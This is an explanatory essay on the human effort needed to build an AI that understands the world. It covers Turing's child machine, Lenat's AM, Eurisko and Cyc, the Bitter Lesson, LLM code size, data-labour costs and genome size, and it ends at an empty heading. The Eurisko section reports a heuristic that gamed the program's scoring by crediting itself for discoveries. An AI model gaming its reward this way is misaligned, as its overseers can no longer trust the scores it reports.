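# Can a finite programming effort produce an AI that learns to understand the world as well as humans do?

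## What is being asked, and in what sense could the effort be finite?

Programmers can give a computer knowledge of the world by writing the knowledge down themselves or by writing a program that learns it. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared the two approaches in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Turing guessed that a machine could do this with about a billion binary digits of storage, half of what he estimated the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fill. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw none of their work away.

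Sixty workers producing 1,000 digits a day each, with no days off, would produce 21.9 million digits a year and about 1.1 billion in fifty years. That is 3,000 person-years of work, assuming no mistakes and no rewriting. It is a lot of work but not an absurd amount, since a company with a thousand engineers could do it in three years. In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) thought a billion bits was probably too low, but found the number of working days not too far-fetched given modern programming tools.

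Turing wanted a quicker method. An adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so perhaps programmers need only write the state at birth. He proposed a "child machine" that people would then teach. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the mechanism would be easy to program. Teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Hall estimates this work at a fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, less than 1% of the work of programming an adult mind directly. Hall adds that the direct route would also require programming the abilities to learn, form concepts and draw inferences, because adults have them too. Programmers might as well start with those abilities and let the machine learn the rest.

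The 1% covers only the teaching. It excludes the work of writing the child machine, which Turing hoped would be easy but did not estimate.

### The basic terms, and a box with a dial

Suppose a sealed box has a dial numbered 0 to 18 and a gauge that shows one of the same nineteen numbers. Someone has tried three settings, 4, 8 and 11, and each time the gauge showed the same number as the dial. What will it show at 0? The box is only an illustration, but the numbers come from a worked example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026).

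A *learning algorithm* is the written procedure that changes a system in response to data or experience. For the box, it might be to find a straight line, $ax + b$, that passes through all the readings (counting in a circle, so that 0 follows 18). The readings give $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the answer at 0 is 0. The values of $a$ and $b$ are the *learned content*, what the system holds after learning, as opposed to the code that produced it. In a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, the learned content is the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further with feedback and practice tasks.

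Turing knew that some readers would find a learning machine paradoxical, because rules that completely describe how a machine will react seem unable to change. He answered that the rules of operation stay fixed, and that learning changes only more modest, temporary rules. In the box, learning changes $a$ and $b$ but not the instruction to fit a line.

The procedure answered 0 because it searched for straight lines, not because the readings favour 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the readings, split evenly among the nineteen possible answers, with roughly 15 quintillion for each. One of these functions, $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, gives 9. A learner's *prior*, or *inductive bias*, is whatever makes it favour some explanations over others before it has seen the data. In animals, the part of the prior that genes specify before experience is *innate structure*.

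The small number of lines, 361 against 130,321 curves of degree three or less, is not enough to justify treating them specially. Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of exactly 361 curves that contains the rival answer and fits the readings just as well. They also note that a preference for low-degree curves would fail badly on other simple patterns, such as a gauge that shows 0 for every setting below 10 and 10 for every setting from 10 up.

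A prior can rank solutions without forbidding any of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes priors of this kind as "soft" inductive biases. A soft version of the box procedure would allow all 130,321 curves and choose a line whenever a line fits. Some prior is unavoidable, though. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts a 1980 argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that a rule that only repeats its training examples cannot predict anything else. Mitchell thought useful biases included factual knowledge of the domain and a preference for simplicity. Programmers can write a preference for simplicity once, but they would have to supply new facts for every field.

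A *world model* is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. The fitted line is a very small world model. A machine that has it can predict what turning the dial to 0 would do without touching the dial. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions in them before acting.

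Suppose the machine now gets a hundred boxes, nearly all of which follow straight lines. *Meta-learning* is learning how to learn, so that experience on many tasks makes new ones quicker to learn. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes it as two loops. The inner loop learns a single box, and the outer loop changes the inner procedure from box to box, for instance by strengthening its leaning towards lines. Two readings are then enough on the next box, whereas a procedure that favours none of the 130,321 curves would need four. This is a gain in *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If somebody adds automatic scoring and has the machine practise on the boxes by trial and error, the boxes become a *training environment*.

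### Why finiteness alone settles nothing

In one sense the answer is yes. A brain is a physical system of limited size and energy, so physics limits the information it can hold. For a system with a brain's mass and volume, the limit is around $10^{42}$ bits. So if the laws that govern a brain are computable, some finite program reproduces everything it does. But $10^{42}$ bits is $10^{33}$ times the size of the program that Turing's sixty workers would have written.

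In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an even cruder finite program, which holds a conversation by looking up each reply. Programmers write out every sensible conversation of up to an hour. The program finds one that begins with what the two parties have typed so far and prints the next line. Block starts from an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for the hour. That makes $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Sense organs can register only so many distinguishable inputs in a given time, so a big enough table could in principle also give a robot every behavioural capacity that people have.

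Block wanted to show that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own, since a programmer would have thought of any clever pun it made. He also remarks that the table contains no current events, and that programmers would have to rewrite it periodically to keep it up to date. This smaller remark matters more for the question of effort, because it means the work would never end even though the machine is finite.

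The question is whether a real project could do all the human work required, and whether the amount of work stops growing, or nearly stops, as people ask the system to deal with more of the world.

### Counting the work, domain by domain

*Programmer effort* is the human work of designing, writing and tuning a system. One can count it in person-years, in amount of code, or in material that people supply by hand. *Marginal effort* is the extra human work it takes to make an existing system competent in one more domain. If $F$ is the work on machinery that all domains share, and $m_k$ is the extra work for the $k$-th domain, then the total for $n$ domains is

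$$E(n) = F + m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n.$$

If every domain takes the same effort, the total grows for as long as there are domains left. If each takes half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the effort for the first. If the $k$-th domain takes $1/k$ of the effort for the first, the total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a million domains take only about fourteen times as much effort as the first one. The total is strictly speaking infinite, but it grows too slowly to matter to any real project. In practice, the total effort depends on how fast the effort per new domain falls and whether it ever reaches zero.

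In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI and its safety, suggested a measure of this kind, the number of programmer-hours that go into domain-specific content. The other person wanted to compare AI systems by counting the bits in their source code and the bits in their weights. Byrnes replied that training produces the weights automatically, so their size doesn't measure human labour. One of his examples was how much extra code someone would have to write to make AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, control a robot instead. If such changes usually take a great deal of code, one would expect different companies to build different AIs for different fields, but if they usually take very little, one good idea could apply to many fields.

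A post by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, describes a kind of AI for which each new task takes no less programming effort than the last. Such AI could handle any well-specified task, given enough programming for that task. Automated search could even invent a fairly sophisticated concept, "but you need another setup for the next one". People, by contrast, learn new words and concepts all their lives without having to be redesigned first.

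Marginal effort can include work that never touches the learning algorithm. In the discussion of his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes considers an AI that has to run a restaurant. He expects people who think in terms of LLMs to propose a development project, such as collecting a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurateurs or building a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever needed either. If engineers do that work, it counts as marginal effort. The usual reply is that AIs could do it for themselves. This is a good reply, because the measure counts only human work, but it holds only if the AIs really do all of it. If a team spends a year building the tools that an AI then uses to build its own practice restaurant, the team's year still counts.

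### Code length, discovery cost and running cost

A short program may still be hard to find or take a lot of computation to run, and people often confuse these three properties when they argue about this subject.

*Description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. This length depends on what the machine already has. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*, which one can specify with the full text, a compressed file, or, for a reader who has memorised the play, the title. A forty-line script for training a neural network is likewise short partly because it uses large libraries that other people wrote. Those libraries count once toward programmer effort, no matter how many domains use them.

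*Discovery effort* is the work of finding an algorithm, and it can be large even when the algorithm is short. Turing didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. He compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will help.

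Once somebody has an algorithm, using it still takes data and computation. Changing a network from 10 layers to 100 can mean typing one more zero, so the programmer's work is the same, but the network may need far more computation. A program that opens a combination lock by trying every number is short and obvious, but slow. Block's table is also easy to understand, and finding the right entry takes no thought, but the table is too long to write. A small human genome would be evidence about the program's length, but not about how many decades people might need to find something equally compact.

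### What "understand as well as humans" will mean

The standard here is a capable adult with time to study. To meet it, a system has to predict what will happen, explain why, act on what it knows, and learn domains that are new to it. The argument about effort does not depend on whether the system would have any conscious experience.

Prediction alone would be too weak a test. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a program can generate very realistic video of the future and still be an unreliable basis for action if it loses track of hidden conditions and causes. The Shanghai team wants a model that can answer "what is happening, why does it happen, and what will happen?" For the box, that means predicting the next reading and also knowing, for example, that a gear connects the dial to the gauge, that the readings will go wrong if the gear slips, and where to set the dial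 to get a 7.

Learning new domains is on the list because developers can give a system skill in familiar domains without giving it the ability to learn new ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can produce any level of skill, and so hide how little the system can do by itself. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, which is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may only be evidence of its programmers' ability. Chollet therefore distinguishes ordinary generalization, to situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, to situations new to both the system and its developers. A system with zero marginal effort needs developer-aware generalization, because nobody will have prepared it for the new domains it meets.

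People who expect the task to be finite tend to give one of two reasons. The first is that the mechanisms of learning are compact. Byrnes holds that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, more or less runs a single learning algorithm, and he notes that eight billion people with basically the same brain design can take up industrial design, or anything else, without a redesign. The second is meta-learning. Even if good learning takes many methods, the system might find them itself, much as Turing imagined a machine using induction to arrive at rules for choosing the quicker of two methods. Sceptics answer that the world is too complicated. If its domains have little in common, each may need its own machinery, and one commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the brain's algorithm could be so simple when reality has "a surprising amount of detail". Sceptics also answer that learning needs priors.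 Hall, who ultimately sides with the optimists, sets out the argument that faster learning takes a stronger bias, which narrows what the learner can learn, so no usable learner is fully general. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that meta-learning does not avoid this problem, because working out which priors suit the world is itself a learning problem that needs a prior. Their proof does not establish how much of that prior programmers would have to write by hand.

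## How much human work have hand-built and learning systems taken?

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried both routes that Turing compared. In the 1970s he wrote programs that he hoped would discover new concepts by themselves. They started well and then stalled. Lenat decided that they contained too little knowledge, and from 1984 until his death in 2023 he led a project to write common sense into a computer by hand. These projects give some of the best evidence on how much human work each route takes.

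### AM and Eurisko

Lenat's first program, AM (for Automated Mathematician, 1976), started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and always worked on the highest-scoring one.

Each concept came with a short Lisp program that checked whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by editing these programs. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places gave it a program for a new concept, "list of lists", and it then looked for examples of that concept and patterns in them. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum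 of two primes. Then it turned to trivial arithmetic and found little else of interest.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat traced both AM's success and its stall to the length of the programs it edited. AM began with short pieces of Lisp, which can express many useful mathematical ideas in a line or two, so an edit often turned one useful idea into another. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and edits seldom produced anything useful. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with length. In a language with twenty symbols, a computer can easily search all 3.2 million expressions that are five symbols long, but not the roughly $10^{26}$ that are twenty symbols long.

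AM also lacked guidance in the new fields it opened up. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute its limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for those fields. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore applied heuristics to the heuristics themselves. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page of code, and at first nearly every edit broke something. Lenat then divided the code among many small labelled slots, such as one for whatever a heuristic prints when it finishes. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

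Eurisko's best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament for a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships. Most entrants brought about twenty large ships, but Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small weapons. It won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat looked over the results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and added others, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. He also had to protect the scoring system, because one heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had designed Eurisko to be able to rewrite its own control code, but he reported that this always led to bugs.

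Eurisko eventually stalled too. Lenat came to think that writing 100 heuristics would produce 1,000 discoveries, while writing 100 rules for finding heuristics would produce 1,000 heuristics and then 10,000 discoveries. Each extra level produced about ten times as many discoveries for the same amount of his work, but the discoveries still ran out, and somebody then had to write more rules.

In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna argued that Lenat's published account of AM did not match how the program worked, and that vague English phrases in the account hid important rules. Lenat did not publish the code, so nobody could check how much of AM's success came from the method and how much from details he had written in. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase noted that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

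### The "bootstrap fallacy"

Critics drew a general lesson from such failures. Hall reports that many people in AI and cognitive science called it the "bootstrap fallacy" to expect any machine to keep improving itself without limit. Besides Lenat's programs, they could point to a long series of attempts at a general learning system. According to Hall, some of these systems learned from experience, but only within an area their designers had marked out, while the others covered many areas but "learned" only when someone programmed them.

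Hall accepts that the dictum is true of many particular machines, but not of all possible ones. His best counterexample is evolution. Like AM, evolution searches, builds something, and then has a larger space to search. By the critics' reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so some searches can keep going as their products become more complex. This is a good reply to the claim that open-ended learning is impossible, but a weaker reply to worries about programmer effort, because evolution had billions of years and programmers would still have to find what made it work.

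Lenat concluded that AM and Eurisko stalled because their content was code, and most edits to a long piece of code ruin it. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence about neural networks, which hold their content as numbers. A small change to one weight usually changes the output only slightly. Training uses calculus to find which changes reduce the error, so it doesn't depend on lucky edits, even when the network has billions of weights. Networks can still stall for other reasons.

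### Cyc, or writing it all down

Lenat instead concluded that Eurisko stalled because it lacked the huge stock of everyday knowledge from which people draw analogies. In a project called Cyc, he planned to enter enough of that knowledge by hand for a computer to start learning the rest by reading.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found facts to write down. They took sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to understand them. A reader can tell that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would then look for the most general version of that fact that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and write it in a formal logic. Next they added related facts, such as that a horse has one head, keeps it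 for life and doesn't share it with another horse. Lenat (1995) gives other examples, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave these facts out because every reader already knows them.

Cyc could then combine statements such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" to infer that someone who sees their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. General rules saved a great deal of work. Cyc would have needed around a hundred million separate statements to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as a moose and a mouse. Instead, the staff connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

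Building Cyc took 2,000 person-years over four decades, by Lenat and Marcus's count. That is two-thirds of what Turing's estimate implies for programming a whole adult mind. In the 2025 essay *Cyc*, Liu puts the result at 30 million rules and the cost at $200 million. The first published plan, from 1985, allowed about 150 person-years to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles, after which the team expected to use Cyc on other problems in AI.

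These figures suggest that adding a statement to Cyc came to take somewhat less work. By 1995 Lenat's team had spent about a hundred person-years and written about a million statements, or about 12 minutes each if a working year has 2,000 hours. The remaining 1,900 person-years produced about 29 million more, or about 8 minutes each. Liu finds a sharper fall in effort, roughly sevenfold, after 2015, but by then Cyc's customers may have been supplying business rules that were already in writing, which are easier to encode. Lenat had hoped that each piece of knowledge would make the next much easier to add, until people hardly had to help at all, but after thirty years people still had to do the work.

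Cyc's team also had to write many reasoning methods, because Cyc's logic was so expressive that a general procedure for drawing conclusions was far too slow. They wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one that solves quadratic equations and one that balances chemical equations. The number of these reasoners grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked human experts how they took shortcuts, and often wrote another reasoner. The team kept the general procedure as a last resort. After Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, they switched it off with no loss.

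Sceptics about a single learning algorithm would predict something close to this, since one general method failed and a thousand narrow ones replaced it. But the general method drew conclusions using logic, so its failure is only weak evidence about methods that learn from data.

A bigger staff would not have solved the problem. In Cycorp's experiments, larger teams usually got less done in total because their work became less coherent and their chains of reporting grew longer. So it may be too simple to divide Turing's estimate among a thousand engineers and conclude that they would finish in three years.

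MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's work for hospitals and financial firms. For each new customer, staff interviewed experts and read documents. In one case, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, which suggested they knew each other. Cyc can also show every step of its reasoning, which is an advantage. But it never began to learn mainly by reading, and Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a paper sympathetic to the aim, calls Cyc's reception outside the company "lukewarm" and says its closed nature may be one reason.

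A defender could say that Cyc was simply unfinished. In 1991 Lenat estimated that reading would take over from hand-coding at about ten million facts. In 2001 he thought a typical person knew about a hundred million. Cyc passed ten million without reading taking over, and got less than a third of the way to a hundred million. At its average rate, reaching a hundred million would take about 6,700 person-years, which a rich government or company could afford. But nobody has shown that a hundred million statements would add up to an understanding of the world.

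### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Cyc became a test case in a debate that began in 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. They argued about whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world. That depends partly on whether intelligence comes from a few insights into architecture, which a small team might find, or from a large amount of content, which takes many people a long time to accumulate.

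Hanson thought Lenat's lesson was plausible. Lenat held that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers would do better to build up a shared store of knowledge than to restart every project from scratch. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's content, and he expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing.

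Yudkowsky thought that Cyc held hardly any knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless string and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but its statements about horses and barns would no longer be about anything, because an English-speaking reader had been supplying their meaning.

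*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, finds Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc. The most capable AI systems have not needed to import anything from it. They learned from ordinary human writing first, the reverse of the order Hanson expected. But the review also finds Hanson right about much else. Most of the field settled on a single kind of neural network, the transformer, for language, speech and images, whereas Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to stay so different that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Yudkowsky had also thought that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a human's, while Hanson had expected broad abilities to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". The leading systems have both.

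Hanson and Lenat were right that content was a bottleneck, but writing it by hand was a poor way to get it. The architecture turned out to be simpler than even Yudkowsky had expected, and he later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity it took to produce systems that generalise.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a field into programs. This helped at first, but progress then slowed, and eventually a general method, search or learning, did better by using much more computing power. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods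 that can find and capture this complexity.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Its builders asked doctors how they reached a diagnosis and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, so the program lacked any skill that the doctors could not put into words.

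Even systems that relied on search or learning needed some human work. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used massive search, but its engineers and the chess masters who advised them also tuned thousands of features for judging positions. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, relied less on human knowledge of the games. It used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without examples of human play, and it beat the best specialised programs at each. Its programmers still had to supply the rules of every game.

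*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The first was specially trained and used a hand-written strategy for producing thousands of candidate programs for each problem, sorting them into groups and choosing which to submit. Under the contest's limits, it placed around the middle of the field. A later model, o3, had no such strategy and scored above the threshold for a gold medal. It had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing the answers.

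### How long is the code of a language model?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published several small but complete programs for building language models. His nanochat (October 2025) covers the whole process, from training on raw text to a chat page in a web browser, in about 8,000 lines of code. Its basic version trains a model with about 560 million weights in four hours, using about $100 of rented computing. One setting, the number of layers, controls the model's size.

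A working language model can be written in few lines even without the large libraries that nanochat relies on. In February 2026 Karpathy published microgpt, which uses only what comes with Python. In about 200 lines it defines a small transformer, works out how to change each weight, trains the model and produces new text. It has only 4,192 weights, learns from a list of 32,000 first names, and makes up new names that sound plausible. The same code would be far too slow to be practical for a large model. Karpathy thinks the 200 lines contain all of the essential algorithm, and that everything else in a modern system is there for efficiency.

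The content a system learns can be far larger than its learning algorithm. Kimi K2, a model released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights. If programmer effort were only the length of the learning algorithm, the question would be settled, and the effort required would be a few pages.

### What the short code leaves out

Building a large model also takes a large staff. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion weights, lists more than 500 contributors. If 500 people had each worked on it for a full year, their total effort would be a quarter of what went into Cyc. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 contributors, which by the same crude measure is more than the whole of Cyc. Many of these people did work that the 200 lines don't require, such as keeping thousands of processors running together. During one 54-day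 period of training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of them automatically, but engineers had to write that software. Most of this work is shared across subjects and so belongs to $F$ in the formula for total effort, because a model doesn't need a new computing cluster for each subject it learns.

Paid human data is different because people often have to produce it separately for each field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in a 2022 paper. In October 2025 Mercor, one of several companies that supply experts to AI laboratories, said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, that comes to about 3,200 person-years of work a year, more than Cyc used in four decades.

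Training environments are the newest expense. According to the Transformer article, much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use came from practice in these environments on tasks with clear right answers, such as programming problems and proofs. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. In early 2026, people in the business told Epoch AI, a research group, that a single task typically cost between $200 and $2,000. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. If all of that money paid for labour at $100 an hour, it would buy 5,000 person-years of work, but the real figure must be lower because the prices also cover computing and profit.

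### Fifteen trillion tokens

The largest human contribution is one that the laboratories mostly did not commission. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words. Suppose people wrote them at 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Then

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{1{,}000 \times 2{,}000} \approx 5.6 \text{ million person-years.}$$

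The estimate is rough. Some of the text is computer code, machine-generated or repeated, but the rate of 1,000 words an hour leaves out the time spent on research for a textbook or scientific paper. Even if the figure is ten times too high, it is still far above everything else on the list.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Turing's estimate for programming an adult mind | 3,000 |
| Cyc, as counted by Lenat and Marcus | 2,000 |
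| 500 Llama 3 contributors, if each gave one full year | 500 |
| One year of Mercor's contractors, at the 2025 rate and $85 an hour | 3,200 |
| Writing 15 trillion tokens of text | 5.6 million |

On one reading of the last row, language models are hand-built too. Lenat's staff wrote knowledge in logic, while language models learn from what billions of people wrote in English, Chinese and Python. On this reading, the short code works only because people had already written the knowledge down. The Transformer article points out that most of what language models know still comes from human-made data, mainly text, and that practice with automatic checking refines how they reason but doesn't teach them about the world from scratch. Sutton has questioned whether language models are a good example of his lesson, because they take in so much human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their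 own experience to overtake them.

This text can also be seen as the culture that any child receives. Nobody expects a child to reinvent arithmetic or discover the circulation of the blood. A person raised without language or teaching would not meet the standard of a capable adult with time to study, and an adult who studies uses a library. If the library counts as part of the world for human learners, it seems unfair to count it as the programmers' work when the learner is a machine. A model does read far more of it than any child could, but that is a difference in sample efficiency rather than in programming effort.

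For programmer effort, the second reading is better. People wrote the text for each other and would have written nearly all of it without language models. The same text can also be used to train the next model, whereas Cyc's statements were useful to hardly anything except Cyc. But the first reading is right that nobody has shown the learning algorithm could do without the text. AlphaZero did without human examples in board games, which have exact rules and which a computer can play millions of times. David Silver, who led that work, raised more than $1 billion in 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that has no product yet but aims to do the same much more broadly.

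The free supply also has gaps. There is plenty of writing about laundry, but far less first-person video of somebody folding it. According to Transformer, startups now pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and do housework. A child gets this experience free by living in a home. Where the existing record of human life is thin, developers have to pay for a new one, which adds to their costs.

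### Is the effort per new domain falling?

Spending on human data and practice tasks has clearly risen. This doesn't show whether adding one more domain now takes more effort, because total effort is the number of domains times the average effort for each. A laboratory might spend ten times as much because each new domain has become harder to add, or because it is adding a hundred times as many.

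The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel was more pessimistic in a December 2025 essay. Laboratories were paying for AI models to practise particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in a spreadsheet. He argued that this preparation would have little point if AI models were about to learn on the job as people do. He described a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a certain kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that human workers don't need a special training programme for each small task like this, and that every workplace has a great many such tasks. Byrnes made much the same point about restaurant owners.

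A laboratory that trains a skill into a model can run millions of copies, whereas training a person produces only one skilled person. Paying for the model's practice could therefore make good business sense even if a better learner were only a year or two away. This explains the spending, but it doesn't reduce the effort each new skill takes. If every new skill still needs its own set of tasks, the total cost keeps growing with the number of skills.

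A stronger reply is that practice in one domain helps in others. There is some evidence for this, but it is uneven. Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), tested more than twenty open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematical problems alone, using two methods. When it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often became worse at other things. When it learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, it also improved at other kinds of reasoning and at tasks outside reasoning.

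This counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument. Some practice tasks are more like school exercises than entries in Cyc, because they improve habits that are useful in many fields, such as checking an answer or trying a second approach. Shared methods have also removed much of the work of moving between domains. In the 1970s, building a program to diagnose infections was almost no help in building a chess program. Now an improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images together, and one trained model can discuss infections, chess and contract law without anyone writing separate code for each.

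But Patel is right that if a system learned a new job as a person does, outsiders would not first have to turn the job into a thousand scored exercises. Training on such exercises also works best where software can check the answer. Transformer reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations with no clearly correct move. For such work, people may have to write the scoring rules or judge the results themselves.

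How much this matters depends on what counts as a domain. The US government's main occupational database lists about a thousand occupations. If preparing a model for each took ten person-years, the total would be 10,000 person-years, or only about three years' work for Mercor's contractors at the 2025 rate. If every workplace needed its own preparation, as in Patel's example of the slides, there would be millions of domains, with new ones every day, and the work would never end. To decide between these cases, we would need to know how many paid tasks each new generation of models needs to reach a given standard in a field that nobody had trained it for, a number that laboratories publish far less readily than test scores.

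## Does the size of the genome show that the learning machinery is small?

One learner already meets the standard, and biologists know how long its instructions are. A human being grows from a *genome*, a set of DNA that holds about as much data as an old compact disc. People who expect the programming effort to be bounded often argue from this fact, roughly as follows:

1. The genome specifies a newborn's brain, including whatever enables it to learn.
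2. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information.
3. With an ordinary upbringing and time to study, the newborn becomes a capable adult.
4. So less than a gigabyte of instructions can specify a learner that reaches the human level.

We can make this argument by counting the letters in the genome, without knowing how the brain learns, provided that nothing else contributes much to the design of the learning machinery.

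### From base pairs to megabytes

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each has one of four possible values, so recording it takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which gives

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes}.$$

This is about six times the billion bits that Turing guessed an adult mind would need.

Most of the genome probably has no function that depends on its exact sequence. Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so important DNA changes slowly, and biologists can look for it by comparing species. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (2023) compares 240 species and finds that at least 332 million human bases, about 10.7% of the genome, have changed unusually little. At two bits each, they hold 83 megabytes. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional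 noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses variation among living people, and estimates that mutations do harm in about 7–9% of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. That is roughly 55 to 70 megabytes, plus a few more for protein-coding DNA.

The brain's wiring is far larger. An adult brain has $10^{14}$ or more *synapses*, the connections between neurons, and a full list would have to record where each one leads. Von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022), in *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, allow 33 bits per synapse, enough to pick out one of about ten billion neurons:

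$$10^{14} \times 33 = 3.3 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

This is about half a million times what the whole genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, a very conservative figure that *Lost in translation* discusses, the genome is too small by a factor of about 16,000.

Some animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes $302^2$, or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome could hold that table two thousand times over. The human genome is only about thirty times as long, but it has to produce a brain with billions of neurons. Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in the lecture *Critique of Pure Learning*. He argues that the human genome holds rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections.

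### Nielsen's narrower estimate

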